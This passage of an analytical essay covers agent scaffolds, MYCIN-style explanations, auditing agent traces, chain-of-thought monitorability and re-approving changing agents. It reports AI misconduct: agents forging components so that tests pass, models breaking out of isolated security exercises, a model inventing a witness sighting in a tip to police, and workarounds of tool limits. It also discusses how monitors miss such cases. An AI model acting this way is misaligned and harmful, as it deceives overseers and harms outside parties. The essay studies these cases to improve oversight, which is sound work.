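| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
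| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The scaffold's share would probably be higher on a harder test, because a scaffold can't add much to a score of 97%. On the 51 hardest tasks, which leave more room for improvement, the choice of scaffold made a difference of one task for GLM-5.3, four for Kimi K3 and eleven for Inkling, the weakest of the three. This fits the idea that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, but three models are too few to establish it.

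A simple scaffold can use more tokens than a fuller one. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent, twice as many as in Pi. Simple scaffolds also need maintenance. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts mini-SWE-agent at about 9,000 lines of Python. Its second version changed how it receives commands from the model, so SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable. The fuller scaffolds had problems too. Dan and colleagues had to alter some of the test computers before Pi or OpenCode would install, and 13 runs failed because these scaffolds had replaced a program the tests relied on with a different version.

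### Parts that outlived their purpose

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as its context window filled up, even when it had space left. Anthropic's developers called this "context anxiety" and changed their scaffold to clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work so far. When they tried the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, the behavior was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". They may also have done harm, since according to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 conference talk, they slowed the agent down and sometimes discarded stored context by mistake. Developers could not have learned from an error log that the resets were no longer needed.

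In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described trying to simplify a scaffold for building whole applications. The scaffold used three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator that clicked through the result and reported faults. When asked for a program for making video games, a single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full scaffold produced one that worked. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200.

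The engineer first cut the scaffold back radically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed to work feature by feature, and ran coherently for over two hours without that structure. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built simpler applications without it. The evaluator was still worth using, but only for work at the limit of what the model could do alone.

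Finding the unnecessary parts takes a lot of work. One run of the simplified scaffold took about four hours and cost about $124, so testing the removal of each of ten parts once would cost over $1,200, and a single run is weak evidence. Removing one part at a time can also miss useful combinations of removals, as it did with Wilkins and Ma's medical rules.

Anthropic recommends re-examining a scaffold whenever a new model comes out. Deleting parts lowers N in the upkeep formula, but frequent reviews raise the change rate, r. If a scaffold has half as many parts but each changes twice as often, it needs the same number of edits, though each edit may involve fewer checks.

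Better models also make some parts of a scaffold more useful. On a web research test, Anthropic let models summarize their own earlier work when the history grew too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much room it had to do this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. A developer who had tested the feature only on Sonnet 4.5 might reasonably have removed it. The engineer who simplified the application builder concluded that the range of useful scaffold designs shifts rather than shrinks as models improve.

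### Where the scaffold still makes a difference

Some comparisons show much larger gaps between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 features to add to a large iPhone app. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of them in Cursor, 8% in Claude Code and 2% in OpenCode. They concluded that the design of the agent matters as much as the model.

The sixfold gap between Cursor and OpenCode comes from Cursor completing six tasks and OpenCode completing one. If the two scaffolds were equally good and had seven successes between them in 100 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The tests also checked the text of the agent's changes without running the app. OpenCode completed 8% of the tasks with a different model, GLM 4.6, so its lower score with the first model may reflect a poor match between model and scaffold.

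Tian and colleagues attribute 54% of failures to missing feature flags, the switches that let a company turn a new feature on or off after release. A stronger model might notice from the surrounding code that the company uses these flags. But however good the model is, someone has to tell the agent about any convention that isn't visible there.

*SWE-Nexus* (2026) compared 12 models in three scaffolds, and the leading model depended on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, while two GPT models tied for first in Cline. *SWE-Compass* (2025) ran five models in both Claude Code and SWE-agent. Two did better in Claude Code and three did better in SWE-agent.

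| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hard tasks (from Gertler and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 6.7%, AutoGPT | 21.5%, CORE-Agent |
| *SWE-Bench Mobile* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2%, OpenCode | 12%, Cursor |
| *SWE-Nexus* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, OpenCode | 37.8%, Claude Code |
| *SWE-Compass* | Qwen3-Coder | 21.9%, Claude Code | 27.2%, SWE-agent |
| Linux kernel crashes | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5%, SWE-agent | 75.0%, mini-SWE-agent |

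The tasks are too different for the table to show a trend over time. The CORE-Bench gap is large partly because one scaffold was written for that kind of task and the other was general-purpose. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a better basis for such comparisons because it runs agents under standard conditions and separates the effects of models, scaffolds and tests. Gertler and colleagues report that it covers 21,730 runs. That makes it much broader than a 50-task test, but the number of runs doesn't measure the size of a scaffold's effect.

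Minimal scaffolds also do worse on some kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked agents to answer questions about large programs, write tests and reorganize code. Agents did notably better in Claude Code and Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and explored and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. But models don't always use the features a scaffold provides. Both Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI let a model pass part of a job to a second agent. On the questions about code, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in at least 96% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 1%.

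Suppliers may widen such differences by training a model to work with a particular scaffold. Guo and colleagues describe habits such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors increasingly being trained into models. This leaves the scaffold less to specify, but they expect its job to change rather than disappear.

### Scaffolds that write themselves

If parts of the scaffold remain necessary, AI might maintain them. The method in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that can call a model and a set of tools but contains no strategy for using them.

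1. The program attempts a series of training tasks. For each one, it records which of its functions ran, with their inputs, outputs and errors, and it collects several failed tasks.
2. A second model, the optimizer, reads these records and rewrites the program to repair all the failures together. For example, if three tasks failed because the agent read only the first page of a shop's search results, the optimizer could add a function that reads every page.
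3. The optimizer may change only functions that ran in the failed attempts, and may add a few new ones. It may not write the answers to particular tasks into the code.
4. The new program tries the failed tasks again. Those it solves leave the collection, and the rest stay for a limited number of further attempts.
5. After a set number of repairs, the program attempts 50 separate tasks. If it solves fewer than the last accepted version did, the method discards every change made since then.

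Li and colleagues trained programs on 200 tasks for each of two tests, WebArena-Verified for using websites and BrowseComp-Plus for research questions. They compared the results with those of an ordinary agent, in which the model chooses each tool call.

| Test and model | Ordinary agent | Grown scaffold | Model calls per task, ordinary | Model calls per task, grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% | 26.3 | 3.8 |
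| Websites, gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Websites, Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 37.8 | 5.4 |
| Research, gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Research, gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| Research, Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 29.6 | 5.5 |

Each score comes from 50 tasks and could easily be off by about ten points, but the gains for the smallest model are too large to be chance. The grown scaffolds also cut running costs by 74% to 99%, not counting the optimizer's cost. All three models are far weaker than the best current ones, which would have less to gain.

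The check in step 5 seems to matter. When Li and colleagues removed it in a shorter experiment, success on the checking tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% as later repairs undid earlier ones. On the final test, the version without the check scored 22%, against 36% for the full method. A version that repaired one failure at a time scored 28%, which fits Wilkins and Ma's argument against debugging one case at a time. But Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the gap between 28% and 36% is four tasks. They did use separate tasks for making repairs, checking them and measuring the result.

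The check can still miss regressions because it compares only totals. For example, a set of repairs passes if it fixes three of the 50 tasks but breaks two others.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach in *ReCreate*. Their optimizer proposes a change for each task, with reasons, and then merges the proposals into changes that should help across the whole subject. In one case, it would detect that coding agents were saving their changes in a way that left nothing to submit, and add a check before submission. That check alone could raise the success rate by more than two points. *ReCreate* reports better results than human-designed agents across four subjects, at a lower cost than earlier automated methods, one of which cost about $500 to produce a single agent.

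### Whether anyone has to read the new code

The grown scaffold for websites achieved about 45% with all three models, although the largest has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. The optimizer had written special routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, which evidently accounted for much of the score. So the first objection partly fails here, because the method moved competence from the model into code, as in an expert system. If a shop redesigned its search page, a routine written for the old page could fail, while a model reading the new page might cope. The experiment could not show this because it used fixed copies of the websites.

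A scaffold built by an optimizer may also accumulate code it doesn't need. The optimizer cannot delete existing functions, so obsolete ones stay unless a person removes them. R1 also had redundant rules, but the people who removed them had written them. The maintainers of an optimizer-built scaffold would first have to find out what it contains.

By the upkeep formula, automatic editing would remove two thirds of the work in a system of 100 parts but only a fifth in one of 800, if people still checked the results. These figures come from the earlier invented example where checks grow with the size of the system. Most of the saving in a large system would therefore have to come from automatic checks that people trust enough not to repeat.

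Building those checks can be a large job. Gertler and colleagues describe a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. *Harness Engineering* notes that the team built extensive tooling with fixed, predictable behavior in addition to writing instructions. The team's work moved from writing code to designing the environment in which an agent could write it. That may be a very good trade, but the team still has to maintain the environment.

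An automatic check is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. In Dan and colleagues' tests, agents that could not download a software component sometimes forged one. The forgeries passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied the agent's changes to a clean copy. Gertler and colleagues describe how such changes could accumulate, with an agent editing a test to accept unfinished work, giving a new tool permission to write files, and then switching off the approval step for that tool. Li and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem by fixing the available tools in advance and keeping the checking tasks separate, but they say real use would also require isolation, explicit permissions and validation of the generated code.

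### Access, permissions and records

The resets and feature-by-feature structure compensated for a model's weaknesses. Other parts of a scaffold give an agent access to something, limit what it may do, or record what it did.

| Part | Why it is there | With a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model stopped too early | Delete |
| Building one feature at a time | The model lost track of long jobs | Delete for many jobs |
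| Separate evaluator | The model missed its own mistakes | Use for fewer jobs |
| Tool for testing a kernel | The model can't run one itself | Keep |
| Company conventions | The model may have no way to learn them | Keep |
| Approval before an irreversible action | A person is responsible for the result | Keep |
| Credentials out of the agent's reach | A stolen password could do great damage | Keep, perhaps tighten |
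| Log of the session | People need to know what happened | Keep |

Limits on what an agent can access may become more important as models improve. In an early version of Anthropic's service for running agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access tokens, which work like passwords. Someone could have hidden an instruction in a web page or file telling the agent to read the tokens. Giving each token fewer powers would have helped, but Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token. Anthropic instead moved the tokens to where the agent's code can't reach them.

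In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of other organizations. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that using the scaffold and system prompt from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside a test by more than a hundredfold. The figure applies to one test, but the effect is far larger than any of the differences in success rates above.

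Simplifying a scaffold can also reduce its control over the agent's actions. With a single command-line tool, as in mini-SWE-agent, requests to delete a file or send an email both reach the scaffold as a line of text. Anthropic recommends separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the scaffold can recognize such an action, ask the user about it and record the details, but each extra tool adds maintenance.

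Models can take over some of the work of hand-written scaffolding. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second Claude model judges whether each command is safe. Anthropic advises using it only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, and still sees a use for separate tools when the stakes are high. The developer has replaced some written rules with a model's judgment, but still has to decide when that judgment is good enough.

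Developers usually test whether part of a scaffold is necessary by removing it and checking whether the success rate falls. This test doesn't identify parts that protect people, such as a step that makes the agent ask for approval. An agent without that step will usually finish at least as many tasks, and more quickly, so the approval step will be one of the first parts that a developer or an optimizer relying on this test removes.

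## What a record of rules or tool calls tells an auditor

Someone may later have to find out why an agent took an action, whether or not a person approved it. An auditor would normally start with the trace of the run. Expert systems already kept traces in the 1970s, and MYCIN could use its trace to answer a physician's questions.

### How MYCIN explained itself

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a meningitis patient called J. Smith. MYCIN's 23rd question is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY three times.

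1. MYCIN displays Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. It displays Rule 395: if he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. It displays Rule 543, with three conditions it has already established, including that the meningitis is bacterial. If Smith is also receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

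The physician then answers no. After the consultation, the physician asks how MYCIN determined that Smith had not received steroids, and MYCIN cites Rule 395 and question 23.

MYCIN needed no extra medical knowledge to do this. When a user asked WHY, it showed the rule that needed the answer and the conclusion that rule could reach. Each further WHY moved one rule closer to the diagnosis. HOW traced a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it. MYCIN displayed the same rules it had run, so the explanation accurately described its steps.

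A record of the rules a system used can expose a mistake. MYCIN never asked directly whether the patient, Smith, was taking steroids, but inferred the answer from the physician's reply to a broader question. A physician who had answered no without thinking about Smith's medication could have discovered the mistake by asking HOW. TEIRESIAS used the same kind of record to help experts find faulty rules.

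### Reasons that were not in the rules

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations largely unchanged and was surprised by how little they could help a student. A student who asks why steroids suggest *E. coli* needs to know that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Rule 543 links steroids to *E. coli* but omits the steps in between.

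Another rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug is deposited in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule included neither effect. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they know the reason for it. They might accept blackened teeth if a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work. With a complete trace, an auditor could confirm that MYCIN had followed the rule for a seven-year-old, but not that following it was right for that child.

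Some rules, such as "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant," need little justification. Rules based on cause and effect need much more, and Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the ones they followed were correct. A field for reasons in MYCIN's rule editor would therefore often have been left empty.

The diagnostic strategy was missing too. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacterial infection, so MYCIN investigated them in that order. The rule's author chose that order, but MYCIN had no record of why. The order of the rules themselves was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. If it tried Rule 535 before Rule 543, it asked about alcoholism before steroids, for no medical reason. Deliberate and accidental orderings look the same in a trace, so an auditor could easily mistake one for the other.

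The missing reasons also made the rules harder to maintain. Clancey (1981) reports in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them. Some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. A maintainer who rearranged a rule's conditions to make it easier to read could change which questions MYCIN asked, and in what order.

### Recording the design as well as the run

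Neches, Swartout and Moore addressed this problem in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems Through Explicit Models of Their Development* (1985), a paper from the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. They argued that expert systems both produced poor explanations and were difficult to maintain because builders did not record their design decisions.

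In this approach, the builder separately enters facts about the subject, general principles for solving problems and definitions of terms. A program combines these into a working expert system, writing the final rules itself, and saves every step of the derivation.

For tetracycline, the method might start from the fact that the drug can permanently blacken a young child's teeth and the principle that a doctor should avoid lasting harm if another drug would work. The program would derive the rule about children under eight from these. A physician who asked about the rule could then see the fact and the principle behind it. A maintainer who learned that a new drug had the same effect would only need to enter that fact, and the program would derive the new rule.

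Bench-Capon and Coenen's MAKE project also linked rules to their sources, but people had to create the links and could forget one. In a system whose rules are derived from principles, writing the rules also creates the links. But somebody has to state the principles first, and many of Clancey's physicians would have found that difficult. A rule derived from a wrong principle will also be wrong, even though its source is recorded.

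Agent developers can gain some of this benefit without deriving their instructions if they save a short note with each one, giving the reason for it and the model it was written for. They can't recover this information later from a trace of the agent's runs.

### What an agent's trace contains

A complete trace of an agent includes at least five kinds of record.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves out |
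|---|---|---|
| Instructions in force | What the developer asked for | Why, and how much each instruction influenced the model |
| Tool descriptions sent to the model | Which tools it could choose from | Whether the descriptions matched the tools' code |
| Tool calls | What the model requested | Why it made that request |
| Results | What the model received | Whether the results were true, and any effects elsewhere |
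| Written reasoning | How the model accounted for its next step | Whether that account reflects the actual cause |

Many traces are incomplete. Tool descriptions are particularly easy to lose, because a developer may save only the tools' names and assume anyone can look up the rest. If a tool's owner later rewrites its description, an auditor will read a different text from the one the model received. The auditor also needs to know which versions of the model and the scaffold were running. If the scaffold shortened the history, the original conversation isn't enough, because the model may have seen only a summary.

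Rule 543 in MYCIN's trace both caused its conclusion and explained it. Even a complete trace of an agent does not record the cause of its actions, because that cause is a computation inside the language model, and the written reasoning is only more text that the model produces.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can fail to match what the model did. The model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible justification. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

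Each of these needs a different test. To detect justifications written afterward, researchers can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the hint appears in its reasoning. For the other two, they can alter or reword the reasoning and see whether the model's performance falls. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of these tests.

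The results the companies do report are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is roughly how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehavior. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. That comparison was in the "full-context" condition, where the monitor has the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

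OpenAI adds in its safety overview that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The results therefore don't show that Astra's reasoning is misleading in everyday use, but they do mean that innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong than it was for earlier models.

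According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. This complicates audits of small decisions, such as which of two tools to call. If a model can make the choice without writing anything, its written reasoning may have little to do with the choice.

Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. In its audits, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. The three companies measure different things, so readers can't use these reports to rank their models.

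Some evidence also supports models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, tests whether an explanation makes the model's other answers easier to predict. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and then predicts its answer to a slightly different question. The study covered 18 leading models and concluded that their explanations improve these predictions. That is a good reason to keep written reasoning in the trace. But explanations that improve predictions on average may still be wrong about the single action an auditor is investigating.

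In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that should have been cut off from the internet. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it regularly stated in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

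The investigators took each tool result from an incident involving one model, Claude Mythos 5, and showed it in isolation to separate copies of that model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of the real internet in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions.

The investigators also edited the trace and reran the model from the same point. In one case, they made it more obvious that the internet was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. Changing what the model wrote about its surroundings therefore hardly changed what it did. A developer who had accepted the July explanation might have focused on making exercises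 look less like simulations, which would probably have achieved little unless the evidence was unmistakable. When a tool result stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan.

Editing and rerunning a trace doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, but the investigators couldn't reproduce the original surroundings perfectly. They also tried pausing the run and asking the model about its situation, but the answers varied with the wording of the question. Even so, Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

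### One wrong refund

In an invented example, a shop's support agent has two similar tools, refund_order and refund_item. A customer has bought three things for $240 in total and wants to return one, a $60 lamp. The agent calls refund_order, and the customer gets back the whole $240.

The fault could lie in the model, a tool description, an instruction or the control code. The table shows which records would help an auditor locate it.

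| What the auditor finds | Probable fault | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The description of refund_order reads only "Refunds a purchase" | Tool description | Descriptions as sent to the model that day |
| An instruction reads "Use refund_order for all returns" and is older than refund_item | Instruction | Full instructions, with the dates of edits |
| The scaffold's tool search returned only refund_order | Control code | List of tools in the model's context window |
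| The scaffold shortened the history and left out the lamp | Control code | Exact text sent to the model |
| The model requested refund_item, but the scaffold got an error and tried refund_order instead | Control code | The model's output, saved separately from the call that ran |
| None of these | Model | All of the above |

A plain log of completed calls would have the same entry in every case: refund_order, $240, successful. The written reasoning might not help much more, because "The customer wants a refund, so I will use refund_order" would fit every row except the one in which the model requested the other tool.

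Suppose the auditor finds the vague description. To check whether it caused the error, the auditor can restore the text the model received and run that step 20 times, then run it another 20 times with a clearer description. If the model picks the wrong tool nine times with the old description and never with the new one, the description clearly matters. A single rerun would be poor evidence, because the model would pick the right tool more than half the time even with the old description.

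More than one change might prevent the error. A stronger model might choose correctly despite the vague description, and so might the same model with an extra instruction. Reruns can show which changes would have worked, but the shop still has to decide who should have made one. Here that seems to be the tool's owner, since a clearer description would help every agent that uses the tool.

The auditor also needs to check where an instruction appeared in the trace. In Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the scope of the task made the model stop immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context window, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. So if the shop's agent had an instruction to refund only the items a customer names, the auditor should check how much text came after it. The scaffold may have been at fault for not repeating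 the instruction.

An auditor can rerun an agent only while its model is available. Anyone with a copy of MYCIN's rules and a suitable computer could repeat a consultation years later. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, the developer of a GPT-5 agent can still read its old traces but can't rerun the model to test an explanation of them.

### A false tip in the logs

An auditor can do none of this until someone notices a problem. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its account two days later.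 For 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told the police, the evidence was in logs that nobody had examined closely enough.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page about a homicide had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page didn't describe a perpetrator.

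The trace was detailed enough to assign at least some of the fault. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, log in, open an account, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, which was a gap in the instructions. But the model was also at fault, because the gap doesn't explain the invented sighting, and a false witness statement could reasonably count as destructive.

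The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had reached a detective in July, the police could have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent witness before Anthropic could warn them.

Anthropic's October account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers four kinds of behavior. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of its tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

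According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation doesn't fit the police tip very well, because the model had invented the task itself and nothing prevented it from choosing another.

People miss such cases partly because there are so many traces. When Anthropic investigated the break-ins, it first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including one from January 2026 with a fourth incident, which the company found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Reading the flagged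 transcripts at one a minute would have taken a person about 77 working years.

What such a search finds also depends on what reviewers are looking for. Anthropic reported that the wider search had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins, then discovered the police tip 19 days later. It is unclear whether the tip was among the 481 million transcripts. Even if it was, a reviewer looking for break-ins could have passed over a completed web form.

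Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes a newer monitor that works while the agent is running. When this classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the police tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites, so internet access was expected.

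MYCIN gave its explanations to a physician at the terminal who could reject its advice. Haiku 4.5 sent the tip during an automated test at about 11:30 at night, and the form went straight to a real police department. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and says access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches behavior like this.

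## How long an approval lasts when the scaffold keeps changing

An approval, unlike an audit of past runs, is a judgment about future runs, and it normally rests on tests of the agent as it was on one day.

Suppose a shop tests its support agent before launch and finds that no customer gets a wrong refund. That result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. If the shop later adds a tool for issuing gift cards, the old tests don't show how freely the agent will use it. If a clerk had to approve every refund during the tests, the agent may have proposed some wrong ones that the clerk stopped. The same mistakes will cost money once the shop lets the agent issue refunds without approval.

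Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that an agent's safety-critical behavior comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. OpenAI's hundredfold difference between scaffolds, described earlier, is an extreme example. Approving the model therefore can't replace approving the agent. Reid and colleagues add that agents can each pass their own tests and still fail together, so an organization has to test them in the arrangement it will use.

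### 134 changes a year

In this invented example, a company's agent has 40 tools, and each changes twice a year. The supplier updates the model four times, and the company's staff edit the instructions 50 times. That makes 80 + 4 + 50 = 134 changes a year, or one every 2.7 days. If a full set of safety tests takes a week, the agent will have changed two or three times before the results arrive.

Most of the 134 changes will probably be harmless, but it takes a lot of runs to find out which ones aren't. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

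n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real fall from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five. For a fall from 95% to 92%, the formula gives about 1,055 runs.

| Change to detect | Runs per version, roughly |
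|---|---|
| Success falls from 95% to 85% | 138 |
| Success falls from 95% to 92% | 1,055 |
| Success falls from 50% to 47% | 4,350 |
| Success falls from 95% to 94% | 8,150 |
| A dangerous act goes from 1 in 10,000 runs to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The company can reuse the old version's results, so each change needs 1,055 new runs. At 134 changes a year, that is about 141,000 runs. A run that looks up an order may cost a few cents, but Anthropic's application builder cost $124 per run, and at that price testing a single change would cost about $131,000.

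Testing once a week would reduce the total to about 55,000 runs, but if the score fell, the company would have to work out which of two or three changes caused it. Giving both versions the same tasks usually helps, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Repeating 50 tasks 21 times measures performance on those tasks precisely but gives little information about others.

Even with 1,055 runs, the test would miss a fifth of real three-point falls, and 134 harmless changes a year would produce about seven false alarms. Small losses can also add up. If ten changes each lower success by 0.3 points, comparing each version with the one before will probably miss all ten. The company can avoid this by also comparing each version with the one it originally approved. It should save the original results in case the supplier shuts down the model.

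Testing for rare dangerous acts takes far more runs. If an agent completes n runs without a dangerous act, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without one. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would still commit a dangerous act about once a day.

For such acts, it is usually better to test situations likely to prompt them, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to send out customer records. These tests find weaknesses in fewer runs, but they don't measure how often the situation occurs in normal use. Removing the agent's access to the records is more reliable still, because the agent then can't send them to anyone.

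### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes, none of them to a model, made its coding agent worse for some users in March and April 2026.

| Change to the scaffold | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
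| Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive behavior |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Tests did show that the first change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, which Anthropic thought was a good trade. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it.

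The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that someone had left and resumed. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed also accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

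The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that test, but if the normal score were around 50%, reliably detecting a three-point drop would take over 4,000 runs. The instruction hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so this was also an interaction failure.

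Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The last correction came 47 days after the first change, and the scaffold kept changing in the meantime. Anthropic fixed the second problem in version 2.1.101 on April 10 and the third in version 2.1.116 on April 20, so there may have been 15 releases in ten days.

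These failures reduced quality, so users had good reason to report them. A loss of safety could last longer. If a change made an agent slightly more likely to skip an approval step, users would get their results sooner, and few would complain.

### Ways to keep an approval current

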